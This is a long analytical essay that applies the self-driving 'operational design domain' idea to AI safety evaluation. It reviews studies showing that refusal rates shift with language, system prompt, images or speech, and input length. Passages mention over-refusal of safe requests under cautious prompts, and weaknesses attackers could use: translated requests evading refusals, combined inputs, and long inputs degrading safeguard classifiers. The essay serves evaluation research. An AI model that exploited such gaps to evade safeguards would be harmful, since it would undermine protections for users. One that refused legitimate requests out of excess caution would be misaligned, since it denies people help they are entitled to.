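A critic could object that writing down a system's conditions gives companies an excuse, because they can then blame any accident on the conditions or on whoever used the system in them. Waymo's public statements lean slightly in this direction. It attributed the Atlanta stranding to the speed of the storm and the November recall to "unusual circumstances", a phrase reported in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

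But a public declaration also lets others hold the company to its claims. Anyone can compare "all rain" with a recall over flooded roads and a series of pauses for storms, and see that the claim was too broad. Waymo submitted that wording to a California regulator in August, after the flood recall and the Atlanta incident. Without a declaration, critics could have challenged only a general promise of safety. Regulators can use the declaration too. The state's utilities commission explains that California requires manufacturers to name the domain when they apply for a permit (CPUC, 2026), and in November the DMV could withdraw freeways without withdrawing city streets.

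This reply only works if the declaration is specific and matches what the company does. Waymo's statement also reserves the right to adjust "operating parameters" at any time, but doesn't list them. The flood filing mentions weather controls without giving a rainfall threshold, and never defines a "higher-speed" road. An outsider therefore can't check whether a given car was within its limits at a given time. A company could publish a broad domain, give its engineers a narrower one, and cite whichever suited it after an accident.

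Waymo also could not easily blame anyone else, because it built the system, owned the cars and decided where they went, and nobody was on board in San Antonio. A duty that applies at the boundary of the operational design domain, like the one in the United Nations rules, would matter more for a product with many independent users.

### What an AI developer could copy

An AI developer has Waymo's degree of control only over a *hosted* model, which runs on the developer's own servers and is accessed over the internet. If such a model gave dangerous answers about uploaded photographs, the developer could switch off image input for everyone that day and fix the problem later. Some of the model's boundaries are also far easier to measure than floodwater, because a server can count tokens exactly and tell an image from text. A user's intent, like the depth of a puddle, is harder to measure, so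 a developer that tried to exclude harmful purposes would face Waymo's choice between relying on a late signal and restricting too much.

The developer has less control when another company builds a product on the hosted model. The developer can still cap the context length or withdraw the model, but the other company writes the system prompt and connects the tools.

The developer of a downloadable model gives up this remedy. Users run copies on their own machines, often with changes, and the developer may not know who they are. It can publish a corrected version and a narrower declared domain, but it cannot apply either to the copies already in use.

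## Two proposals to carry the idea over to AI

Someone would have to write down an AI model's permitted conditions before its developer could narrow them overnight, as Waymo did with its cars. Two papers propose ways to do this. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, offers categories for describing where an AI system operates and whom it affects. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, list what evaluators must specify before they use data from a deployed system to compare it with something else. Both papers are purely conceptual, and neither applies its scheme to a general-purpose model to check whether the resulting safety claims hold up better.

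### The case for an operating envelope

Trail of Bits, a computer security company, published Khlaaf's paper in March 2023, and the paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv in June 2026. Her examples of general models include GPT-3, Bard and Stable Diffusion, so she was writing before AI agents that browse the web and run code became common.

Khlaaf starts from safety engineers' definition of "safe", which is that a system doesn't harm the people and things around it. AI researchers often ask whether a system follows human values and intentions, which they call alignment. Khlaaf treats alignment as one more requirement on what the system should do, because a system can do what its makers intended and still hurt someone. For example, a self-driving car has to get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not change lanes if this would force another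 road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement and fail the second by cutting in front of another car.

Whether a system causes harm depends on its surroundings, so an assessor has to know those surroundings. According to Khlaaf, most AI auditors examine general properties of a model without asking where people will use it. If the model can attempt almost any task, the assessor has to consider every application and its risks at once, which she calls intractable. She proposes defining an ODD for AI systems and assessing risk within it.

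She compares this with type certification in aviation, where a regulator approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. Nobody has a standard method for certifying a "generic" vehicle across all domains. She thinks it would be unproductive to assume that AI assessors must first solve the equivalent problem for general models.

The comparison shows that an industry can make its products safe without a theory of vehicles in general. But an aircraft's design also limits what people can do with it. An airliner certified for passenger flights can't operate under water, whereas a general-purpose model can draft a poem and interpret a medical scan for the same user within a minute. Narrowing the assessment makes it feasible, but people can still use the model just as easily for everything else.

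### Five categories

Khlaaf's taxonomy has five top-level categories, and organisations can add their own:

1. Application: the field in which people use the system. She lists 17, including human health, law, finance and journalism.
2. Users and agents: everyone with a part in the system's life, such as end users, people whose data went into it, the workers who label that data, and the "human in the loop" who checks or corrects it.
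3. Vector: the part of the system through which a hazard arises or spreads, such as training data, source code, a sensor or an interface.
4. Protected characteristics: 19 traits linked to discrimination, among them age, disability, race and language.
5. Assets: what the organisation has to protect, including its data, computing power, money and staff.

The automotive taxonomies mostly describe what surrounds the car. Khlaaf's taxonomy also includes people and the system's own components, which is closer to what the engineers interviewed by Heyn and colleagues wanted.

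An assessor using the taxonomy picks an application, then goes through every category and subcategory, even those that don't look risky, and asks what hazards could arise from their interaction. The assessor records each hazard as a row in a table.

### One row of the hazard table

One of Khlaaf's rows concerns a program that classifies photographs of skin as cancerous or not. The hazard is that its training data doesn't properly represent some groups. The trigger is that someone uses the program on non-white skin. The assessor then fills in the five categories: human health, end user, training data, race, and data as the asset. The potential effect is that the program is more likely to miss a cancer or classify it as benign.

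The last step is to assign a *hazard risk index*, which combines a number for severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4, with a letter for frequency, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The skin classifier gets 2B, meaning critical and probable. Assessors use the index to decide which hazards to address first. They then add mitigations, recalculate the index, and repeat until no undesirable risk remains. In Khlaaf's example, the fields for the mitigation and the new index are blank.

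Another assessor could reasonably dispute both halves of "2B". Khlaaf's severity scale puts death in category 1, and a missed skin cancer can kill. No data supports the "B", because she leaves estimating likelihood outside the scope of her paper. She explains that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so engineers can't derive a failure rate from the design. The frequency bands can also be very wide. In another of her examples, "occasional" ranges from one in a thousand to one in ten.

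A more basic problem is that the row names a hazard without setting a limit, whereas a driving domain sets one for rain. A doctor who reads the entry "race" learns that skin colour matters, but not which patients the program works for. A declaration would need to list the skin tones in the test images and the error rate for each. Khlaaf's categories are useful for finding conditions that need limits, but somebody still has to set those limits.

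### What evaluators would have to add

Her other two rows deal with a software fault that makes a car accelerate and with distress among workers who label toxic material. None of the three rows covers how a general-purpose model responds to a user's request, and the taxonomy has large gaps for anyone reporting an evaluation of those responses.

Language appears only as a protected characteristic. This leads an assessor to ask whether the system treats Swahili speakers unfairly, which is a useful question but separate from whether the model still refuses harmful requests in Swahili. If it doesn't, an English speaker who belongs to no disadvantaged group could exploit that weakness with translation software.

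Prompts have no attribute of their own either. They could go under "input data" or "interface", but the taxonomy doesn't require the wording of the system prompt or the style of the user's requests. It lists "tooling" among the assets that the organisation owns and must protect, so that entry doesn't record which tools the model can call. Context length is missing, so an evaluator could follow the whole taxonomy without revealing whether a test used one short question or a conversation of 100,000 tokens.

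Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, fill part of this gap for AI agents. They separate two decisions. The first is whether the agent may act at all, which depends on whether its surroundings are inside the ODD. The second is how much freedom it gets there, which they write as

*E* = (*L*, Π, *H*)

where *L* is the level of autonomy, Π the set of permitted actions and tools, and *H* how long the agent may run before a checkpoint. All three can change with the surroundings, much as a car's permitted speed changes with rain.

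Their example is a care robot, directed by a language model, that has to visit three rooms before 15:00. One room is off limits because of a clinical procedure, so the system blocks that part of the plan. A corridor is dim but still inside the domain, so the robot may use it at a limited speed. The proposal covers tools and running time, but not language or context length. It is only a sketch of an architecture, and they list estimating the probabilities it relies on as an open problem.

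### From crash reports to an evaluation contract

Companies and regulators collect a lot of data about self-driving cars. In a September 2026 paper, Lin and colleagues examine how far three sources of this data can support claims that one system is safer than another, or safer than a human.

California required companies testing automated cars on public roads to report their mileage and their *disengagements*, the occasions when the car stopped driving itself or the test driver took over. Miles per disengagement is a poor basis for ranking the companies because each chose its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy. A company that stayed on quiet streets could look better than one that sought out difficult junctions. The reports also left out tests in other states, on private roads and in simulation. California has since changed its reporting rules, which makes comparisons over time difficult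 too. The state's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of each permit holder's activity, not as comparisons between companies.

Federal crash reports, which NHTSA collects under a standing order, record events that matter more to the public. Some early reports are incomplete or unverified, companies differ in how much they can find out about a crash, and several reports may describe the same one. The reports also don't adjust for distance driven, so a simple count would treat ten crashes in 100,000 miles the same as ten in ten million miles.

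Studies that adjust for mileage solve that problem. In one that Lin and colleagues discuss, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers. The result still depends on whether the human figures come from similar places, roads and conditions. Severe crashes are so rare that demonstrating a difference in them takes hundreds of millions of miles, far more than this study had. Public crash databases don't contain the mileage, so the study needed Waymo's involvement, which gives outsiders a reason to want an independent replication.

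The paper derives five kinds of mismatch between data and claims from these cases. It proposes an *evaluation contract*, a written specification of the assumptions that connect data to claims, with a requirement for each kind of mismatch. The AI examples in the last column are illustrations, since the paper works through only the driving case.

| Mismatch | In driving | What the contract must specify | Possible AI example |
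|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Disengagements stand in for safety | The capability in question, and why the measured outcome represents it | Refusals of blunt requests stand in for resistance to misuse |
| Exposure | Crash counts without mileage | The opportunities for failure, as a denominator | Harmful answers without the number of requests |
| Domain | Results applied to roads or weather outside the study | The deployment conditions and the scope of the claim | English results applied to every language |
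| Capture | Companies learn of different shares of their crashes | How evaluators generate and classify the observations | A grading program misses answers that are partly harmful |
| Governance | Only the operator has the full mileage | Access to data, choice of comparison, transparency and independence | The developer chooses the rival model and its settings |

The choice of denominator can greatly change a failure rate. Suppose a model holds a million conversations, 1,000 of which contain a harmful request, and it complies with 50 of those requests. Its failure rate is 0.005% per conversation and 5% per harmful request. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how often conversations go wrong, while the second measures how well the model resists attempts to misuse it.

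### Why the domain is part of the claim

Lin and colleagues argue that the deployment conditions define the population a claim is about, so evaluators shouldn't treat the domain as a qualification to add once they have a result. A failure rate reported without those conditions is incomplete, like an average height reported without the group it describes.

Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in English and 80% in a second language. If *w* is the share of requests in English, its overall refusal rate is

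*R* = 0.99*w* + 0.80(1 − *w*)

*R* is about 98% when 95% of requests are in English and 89.5% when half are in each language, even though the model's behaviour in each language is the same. An evaluator who reports "98%" has made an assumption about the users, stated or not. The figure would badly mislead a company in a country where most people write in the second language.

The paper therefore recommends starting with the claim and working out what evidence it needs, instead of starting with whatever data is available. Khlaaf made a similar point in *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, her submission to a US government consultation. She argued that audits should verify specific claims, with benchmarks as evidence, and that a claim "may hold true only within the boundaries of that scope". Lin and colleagues add a practical reason to decide early what evidence to collect,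 because developers often can't recover information about exposure or failures that they didn't record from the beginning.

The contract requires evaluators to define the deployment conditions but doesn't list which attributes to describe for an AI model, so two evaluators could both comply and report completely different things. It is also designed for comparisons, while many claims about AI models concern a single model. Its authors acknowledge that how far it transfers beyond driving needs further investigation. Khlaaf's taxonomy includes the kind of list the contract needs but lacks a link to evidence, which the contract provides. Nobody seems to have combined the two and tried them.

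### Does a general-purpose model have a domain?

SAE's definition of an ODD requires that a system be specifically designed for its domain, but the makers of a general-purpose model didn't specifically design it for banking or for Swahili. They trained it on a huge amount of text, and it turned out to handle both to some degree. If the idea depends on a designed domain, the developer seems to have nothing to declare.

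This objection goes too far, because developers do design some of the conditions. They set a maximum context length, decide whether the model accepts images, and build the connections it uses to call tools. For these attributes, a general-purpose model has a designed domain much as a car does. The objection is much stronger for subjects, purposes and languages, and many harms depend on these attributes.

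Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, accept this open-endedness. They write that a safety case for an advanced general-purpose model doesn't have to cover one specific use, and that the relevant context will often be a wide release in which many people use the model however they like. Assessing a model for such a release is close to what Khlaaf calls intractable.

Buhl and colleagues and Khlaaf disagree less than it seems, because they have different claims in mind. Buhl and colleagues focus on catastrophic risks, and their sample safety case is built on the claim that the model can't cause such harm even if it tries. If that is true, it doesn't matter much whether the user is a banker or a biologist. Khlaaf's hazards include discrimination and missed diagnoses, which take a different form in each application, so no single finding about what the model can't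 do would rule them all out.

Even the argument from incapability, which leaves the use open, comes with conditions. The sample case of Buhl and colleagues specifies who has access to the model and what monitoring is in place. It also leaves a margin for improvements in prompting and surrounding software over one year, and for further training, after which the developer has to write a new safety case.

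In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report, Dobbe (2025) takes a much harder line, concluding that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. In his view, safety belongs to the whole system, including the operators, the users and the organisation around the model, and engineers can never build it into the model alone. If he is right, a developer's declaration about a bare model can't establish safety, however detailed it is. It could still help a hospital or bank assess its own system, a more modest purpose than an ODD has in driving.

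### A domain for each use

Khlaaf answers the objection by arguing that a general model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Each use then supplies the domain, so the model doesn't need one of its own. The same hazard can also have different causes and consequences in different applications. For example, an invented fact is a nuisance in a birthday speech but may be dangerous in a prescription.

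The main drawback is the amount of work. One choice from each of Khlaaf's lists of 17 applications, eight user roles, 19 protected characteristics and seven assets gives 18,088 combinations, before counting vectors. Most would be trivial, but her method requires assessors to consider every category, even when it doesn't seem to pose a risk. This partly brings back the intractability she found in general audits, although the many organisations that use the model now share the work.

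Khlaaf limits this burden in her submission to the government. She considers the full process too rigorous for uses that aren't critical, and wants AI rules to follow those of the sector where the system operates. Stettinger, in *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems*, similarly applies the ODD to systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. This works well for a diagnostic tool, which has a sector and a regulator, but less well for a chat assistant that gives both medical and legal advice although no one has offered it as a product for either.

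Assessors also have to decide what counts as one use. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) points out that people can describe the same system's use as broadly as "social media" or as narrowly as "next-token prediction". "Human health" could cover both explaining hay fever and calculating a dose of chemotherapy, and an assessment of the first provides very little assurance about the second. Defining uses more narrowly makes each assessment more informative but requires more assessments, so a developer who has to pay for them has a reason to prefer broad definitions.

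Finally, an assessment of intended uses doesn't cover users with other intentions. A request for help with a cyberattack is outside a homework assistant's domain, but the model may answer it anyway.

### A domain for each evaluation

A weaker alternative is for evaluators to declare only what they tested. They would list the languages, prompts, input types, tools and context lengths in the test, and claim nothing beyond them. This doesn't require a designed domain or a list of uses, and it takes little extra work because whoever ran the test already knows most of this information. It also fits Lin and colleagues' requirement that evaluators state the scope over which a claim applies.

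*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) goes further and proposes a mathematical method for deriving an ODD from data alone. The method seems more promising for systems whose inputs are measurements, such as altitude and airspeed in aviation, than for a chat assistant, because the ways of phrasing a request have no obvious scale.

This alternative makes the claim much narrower. "Refused 99% of 500 harmful requests in English, in single messages of under 1,000 tokens, with no tools" is honest, but a user with a long Polish document learns almost nothing from it. A developer could also test only the conditions in which the model does well. In driving, a narrow declaration has a commercial cost, because the car is not allowed to drive itself outside the declared conditions. An AI developer can publish a narrow declaration and still sell the model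 for every use, so it loses no business unless customers or regulators treat untested conditions as unsafe.

The claim may be unreliable even inside the declared conditions. Neither Khlaaf's proposal nor the evaluation contract, which is only a few months old, seems to have attracted published criticism by name. But Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, criticise an assumption that matters to both. They argue that defining a domain in human terms can create false confidence, because a machine-learning component doesn't categorise the world as people do. Their example is an image-recognition program that identified street art on a building as a bus. Nobody could have predicted this error from a list of road types and weather. Conversely, fog that makes driving difficult for a person may not be a problem for the program.

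A language model might therefore not behave uniformly across "English". It could succeed on five hundred English requests and still fail often on another style of English that no evaluator thought to list. Ryan and McDermid would rather have engineers probe the model to discover its actual domain, and then design protections around the gaps. They admit they don't know how feasible this is. Until someone shows that it works for general-purpose models, a human-written domain is still worth having, but evaluators should treat its boundaries as hypotheses and vary the conditions inside them too.

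Declaring each evaluation's conditions seems the better minimum for developers, because they can do it now and others can check it. Assessment by use is worth the effort where a mistake could seriously hurt someone, and it becomes easier when those declarations exist. Suppose a hospital wants a model to write discharge letters in Polish from 60-page patient records, using a tool that searches the hospital's database. The developer evaluated the model only in English, on short inputs and without tools. The hospital can see from the declaration that it lacks evidence on the language, the length and the tool, and that it needs to test all three together. It would probably have to run the final tests itself, since the developer has neither its records nor its database.

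## Experiments that change the language, prompt, input type or context length

The hospital with Polish records needs new tests only if a model's safety depends on the language and length of its input. If models refused the same requests in every language, developers could leave language out of their declarations. Researchers check for such dependence by keeping the requests fixed, changing one condition, and counting how many answers change. An attribute is worth declaring if changing it shifts the results by more than the measurement error.

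Those errors can be large. The experiments produce thousands of answers, so researchers usually have a second AI model, the *grader*, decide whether each answer is harmful or a refusal. The grader also makes mistakes, and may make more in some conditions than in others.

### The same tests in ten languages

Government institutes from eight countries and the European Union, led by Singapore, gave two models the same safety tests in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published the first notice of the exercise, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, in February 2025. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which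 anyone can download, but the report labels them Model A and Model B without identifying which is which.

The English test set had 699 prompts: 251 attempts to make the model override its instructions (*jailbreaking*), 148 about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Translators turned these into over 6,000 new prompts, by hand and by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Human annotators then judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and overruled the grader when they disagreed.

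On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Scores in most languages, including widely used ones such as Mandarin and Japanese, were slightly lower than in English, but none was more than about 10 to 15 points behind. The gap depended heavily on the subject. On jailbreaking, only about half the answers in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable for at least one of the models. On privacy, the English score was below that of the best other language, by about 8 points for Model A and 14 for Model B. Results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 points between the two models, so a language gap measured on one model is a poor guide to the gap on another.

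Some of these differences could be chance. Each language's results come from a single run, although repeat runs in English and Japanese were reasonably consistent. With 148 privacy prompts, each rate has a sampling margin of about six points either way, so the 8-point gap is much weaker evidence than the 14-point one. Different people also judged different languages, but Vij and colleagues report that more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers.

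### Errors in translation and grading

Even a correct translation can change what a prompt tests. English names left in a translated prompt make it a mixture of two languages, and a reference to a Japanese celebrity may mean nothing to a Telugu reader. The Cantonese team wrote its prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where some of the prompts no longer described anything wrong. Machine translation had also mixed in Mandarin and simplified characters, which took a lot of editing to remove.

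The automated grader disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. It disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. An evaluator who relied on the grader alone could therefore have an error in the Japanese result larger than the gap between Japanese and English. The most common problem was with answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. The grader often accepted these.

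The jailbreaking results are also limited because testers put the system instructions and the user's text into a single message instead of using a separate system prompt. The results therefore provide little evidence about products that use one.

An outside review, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), notes that Kenya's institute annotated and analyzed the Kiswahili answers but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. The people who know a language best may have little control over how evaluators test models in it.

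### Language gaps in newer tests

Nobody seems to have repeated the ten-language exercise on 2026 models, but smaller studies since then also find gaps between languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small downloadable model, on 75 harmful requests in English and found no unsafe answers. The same requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog produced 35 unsafe answers out of 375, or 9.3%. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because zero out of 75 is compatible with a true rate of about 4%, and because AI models did both the translation and the grading.

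A newer commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, did much better. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), it refused 97.4% to 99.5% of harmful requests across the nine language configurations tested, some of which included Spanish or Chinese. This result is encouraging for widely used languages but isn't evidence about Yoruba. The study also recommends that evaluators record the language of each component of a prompt, because "Spanish" is ambiguous when the instructions are in English and only the request is in Spanish.

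A model that works well in a language may not refuse harmful requests in it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) covers 23 languages and finds that refusals of harmful requests become rarer in languages with less training material. Yet researchers could tell harmful requests from harmless ones from the model's internal activity, with an area under the curve above 0.85 in most languages, where 0.5 would be guessing. A developer's list of supported languages therefore doesn't show which languages have safety evidence.

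### System prompts and willingness to refuse

Before these studies, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2023) had shown that formatting alone, such as spacing and separators, could greatly change a model's accuracy on ordinary tasks. Safety results are harder to interpret than accuracy, because a prompt that makes a model refuse harmful requests more often may also make it refuse harmless ones more often.

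Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate these two effects. They kept the users' requests fixed and tested 72 system prompts. The prompts came in eight families, each of which gave the model a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing, or asking for clarification. Each family had three levels of clarity, from a vague aim to explicit rules with a default for doubtful cases, and each level had three wordings.

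Their method comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make decisions under uncertainty. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of safe requests that it refuses by mistake. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

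*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The first number, *d′*, measures how well refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The second, *c*, measures the overall tendency not to refuse, so a lower *c* means more refusals of both safe and unsafe requests.

System prompts mainly changed *c*. On average, *c* was 0.553 under prompts that prioritised answering and 0.302 under prompts that prioritised refusing, and it was higher under the answering prompts for all 13 models. The differences in *d′* were smaller and less consistent, with family averages such as 2.46 for answering and 2.25 for relying on evidence. Clearer rules also lowered *c*, from 0.506 to 0.363, without significantly changing *d′*.

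With *d′* fixed at 2.4, close to these averages, lowering *c* from 0.553 to 0.302 raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and mistaken refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. A developer who reported only the increase in refusals of unsafe requests would appear to have made the model better at recognising them, when the model had mostly become more cautious.

The evidence is much better for small models than for leading ones. Ten downloadable models (the paper's list has only nine names) answered 850 requests under each system prompt. To save money, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 28 to 30 requests, so a single changed answer moves a refusal rate by at least three points. The grader was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was also one of the models tested. A human checked 105 answers from the three leading models and agreed with the final labels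 on only 72. Most disagreements concerned partial help, so the classification of answers into six types is less reliable than the finding about refusals.

The effect also differs between developers. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of refusals on biological research, tried four alternative system prompts on 36 requests and five models. Refusal rates for Anthropic's models varied by at most 6.7 points. Rates for the other models varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points, mostly because of a prompt that explicitly told the model to be restrictive. A refusal rate for one of those models means little unless the evaluator also publishes the system prompt.

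The grader's prompt can also change the results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compared 12 versions of the grader's instructions, with Claude Sonnet as the grader. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version, and most of the variation came from rewordings that were meant to be equivalent. Two developers could therefore publish very different harm rates for identical behaviour, so the grader's instructions belong in the declaration too.

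### Text, images and speech

Testing input types is difficult because the same request has to keep its meaning in every form. In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) converted each of 972 harmful requests into 24 forms made up of text, images, video and speech, singly or in combination. AI models compared the generated pictures and videos with the original requests, and people settled the doubtful cases. The researchers then tested 11 models, including four of Google's Gemini models.

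A model can look safe because it didn't understand the picture or recording. The researchers therefore asked each model a separate, harmless question about what it perceived, and counted only the inputs it had understood. Five AI graders voted on whether each answer was harmful, and people reviewed the closest votes. On a sample of 500 answers, the graders' majority vote agreed with human judges 89.6% of the time.

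The clearest comparison is for MiniCPM-o 2.6, a downloadable model. It gave harmful answers to 15.6% of the requests it understood when they were presented as text, 49.8% when they combined speech and text, and 62.3% when they combined one kind of image with text. Such a model could pass a text-only test and still be unsafe in an app that accepts images.

Combinations of inputs were a problem for better models too:

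| Model | One input type | Two input types | Speech with pictures or video, plus text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 9.3% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8% | 19.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.9% | 20.5% | 28.8% |
| VITA-1.5 | 5.1% | 36.8% | 36.6% |

These are average rates of harmful answers to requests that the model understood. Gemini 3 Flash did best of the four on single inputs but fell far behind the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on combinations. The paper also combines harmful answers and refusals into one safety score, but the scores it reports for Gemini 3 Pro don't match its formula. Applying the formula to the published rates gives about 0.69 for two inputs and 0.64 for the most complex ones, while the paper reports 0.78 and 0.75. Until somebody explains the difference, the separate rates are a better basis for comparison.

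In other studies, models also usually did worse on safety when the input was not text alone, but the size of the drop varied. *CSR-Bench* (2026) compares inputs containing images with text alone for 12 downloadable models or settings. Safety was lower with images in 11 of them, by up to 13.8 points, and 4.7 points higher in the other. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) presents the same question as text and as synthetic speech. Nearly all models understood safety better with text, and the drop for speech was relatively small in commercial models.

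Speech often changes the output as well as the input. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), which looks at how models respond to an injured person in distress, points out that models give far shorter replies by voice than in writing. A short reply may not have room for a warning, sympathy and clear instructions together. A developer that declares "speech" as an input type should therefore specify whether the model also answers in speech.

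### Short and long inputs

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng et al., 2025) tested 16 models on 1,543 cases, each pairing a risky request with documents from the internet. The documents averaged 5,424 words. Each model received the request alone, then with the documents, once with the request before them and once with it after. An AI grader judged the answers. It had been 92% accurate on a separate test set of 500 samples.

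Every model did worse with the documents. The share of safe results fell from 89.9% to 77.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 73.7% to 40.4% for GPT-4o, and from 74.2% to 13.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Results on short requests did not predict results on long inputs well. Among the downloadable models, Llama-3.1-8B ranked second on short requests but second to last on long inputs.

However, the comparison is biased against long inputs, because a model had to answer safely in both positions to pass with the documents but only once to pass with a short request. If a model were safe 90% of the time in each position, independently, it would pass both only 81% of the time. Assuming independence, the scoring rule would account for about 9 of Claude 3.5 Haiku's 12 lost points but only 19 of Llama's 61. The two answers probably aren't independent, so the real distortion is likely smaller. The scoring might therefore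 explain most of Claude's drop, but Llama's is too large to be explained this way.

Lu and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment to separate the effect of length from that of content. They compared relevant text, irrelevant text and random words, using 400 cases and documents of equal length. All four models tested were least safe with relevant text. In another experiment, with 200 cases, the Llama models kept becoming less safe as the documents grew longer. GPT-4o's rate of safe answers dropped sharply with the first 500 words and changed little after that. For GPT-4o, "no documents about the subject of the request" would be a more informative limit than "up to 8,000 words", though a server can enforce only the word limit by counting.

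These models date from 2024, and no one seems to have repeated LongSafety on models from 2026. The closest newer study, *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025), tests models as agents that use simulated tools to carry out tasks. The researchers lengthened the input with filler text, up to 200,000 tokens in most tests and 800,000 in one for GPT-4.1-nano. As the input grew, GPT-5 kept refusing most harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%.

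It is unclear how far Grok's refusal rate fell, because the abstract gives 10% at 200,000 tokens while the results section describes the rate as half its original level. By then Grok could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so the lower refusal rate doesn't simply mean it had become more dangerous. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks had also halved, which suggests that some of its new refusals came from confusion rather than caution. Evaluators who test long inputs need to report whether the model can still do the tasks, much as Pan and colleagues checked whether models had understood the picture.

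Input length affects safeguards as well as models. *LongGuard* (2026) measures how often text-screening classifiers detect unsafe content. As inputs grew from 250 to 32,000 tokens, the detection rate fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while accuracy on safe text barely changed. The study attributes most of the drop to the composition of long inputs and less to length itself. A developer that relies on such a classifier would have to declare the input length at which it tested the classifier, even if the model behind it accepts much longer inputs.

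### Which attributes have natural values

Language, prompt, input type and context length can each change safety results by more than measurement error, at least for some models, so a declaration should include all four. Some are easier to declare than others. Road speed has a shared unit, and so does rainfall once the period and area are fixed. Context length is the closest AI equivalent, because it is a number that software can count. Languages and input types have common names but no order, so a result in French is weak evidence about Telugu, as is a result on photographs about speech.

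Evaluators still need judgement when a condition has natural values, such as language or context length. The Canadian team found that "Cantonese" could refer to several dialects and two writing systems. Evaluators also can't safely infer results for lengths between those tested, since GPT-4.1-nano refused more at 200,000 tokens than with no filler, then less at 800,000.

The prompt needs two entries, one for the system prompt and one for the style of users' requests. The system prompt can be specified exactly by its text, which a developer that fixes it can publish or show to an assessor. The style of requests is harder to specify. Gupta and Tanwisuth chose eight priorities for their system prompts, and another team could reasonably have chosen five or twenty. Nobody has a numerical scale for how indirect a request is. A declaration that covers "ordinary requests" would be as vague as the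 "good weather conditions" that engineers complained about to Heyn and colleagues.

| Attribute | What a developer could declare | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Cantonese as written in Hong Kong, for instructions and requests | Mixed languages; local law and customs |
| Context length | Up to 32,000 tokens | Whether the documents relate to the request |
| Input type | Typed text with one photograph | The kind of photograph; other combinations |
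| System prompt | The exact text | Any edited version |
| Style of requests | The test set, with a description of how people wrote it | Every style missing from the set |

The best available way to declare the style of requests is to describe the sample. Evaluators can publish the test requests, or show them to an assessor if publication would help attackers, and explain who wrote them and why. This description doesn't set a boundary that software could check during use, but it is still better than claiming that a few hundred requests represent everything users might type.

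### Changing two conditions at once

Most of these experiments change one attribute, but users can combine a long document, a second language and a photograph in one request. The few studies that varied two conditions suggest that the combined effect isn't simply the sum of their separate effects.

Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, combined each input type with each phrasing. Their prompts either asked permission or stated an intention, such as "I am going to print a million of these" beside a picture of a banknote. Text-only prompts named the object instead of showing it. Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, gave up to 400 answers for each input type. Native Japanese speakers judged the answers, and the table shows how many were unsafe.

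| Phrasing | Text only | Image and text |
|---|---|---|
| Asks permission | 10.7% | 7.5% |
| States an intention | 10.7% | 13.9% |

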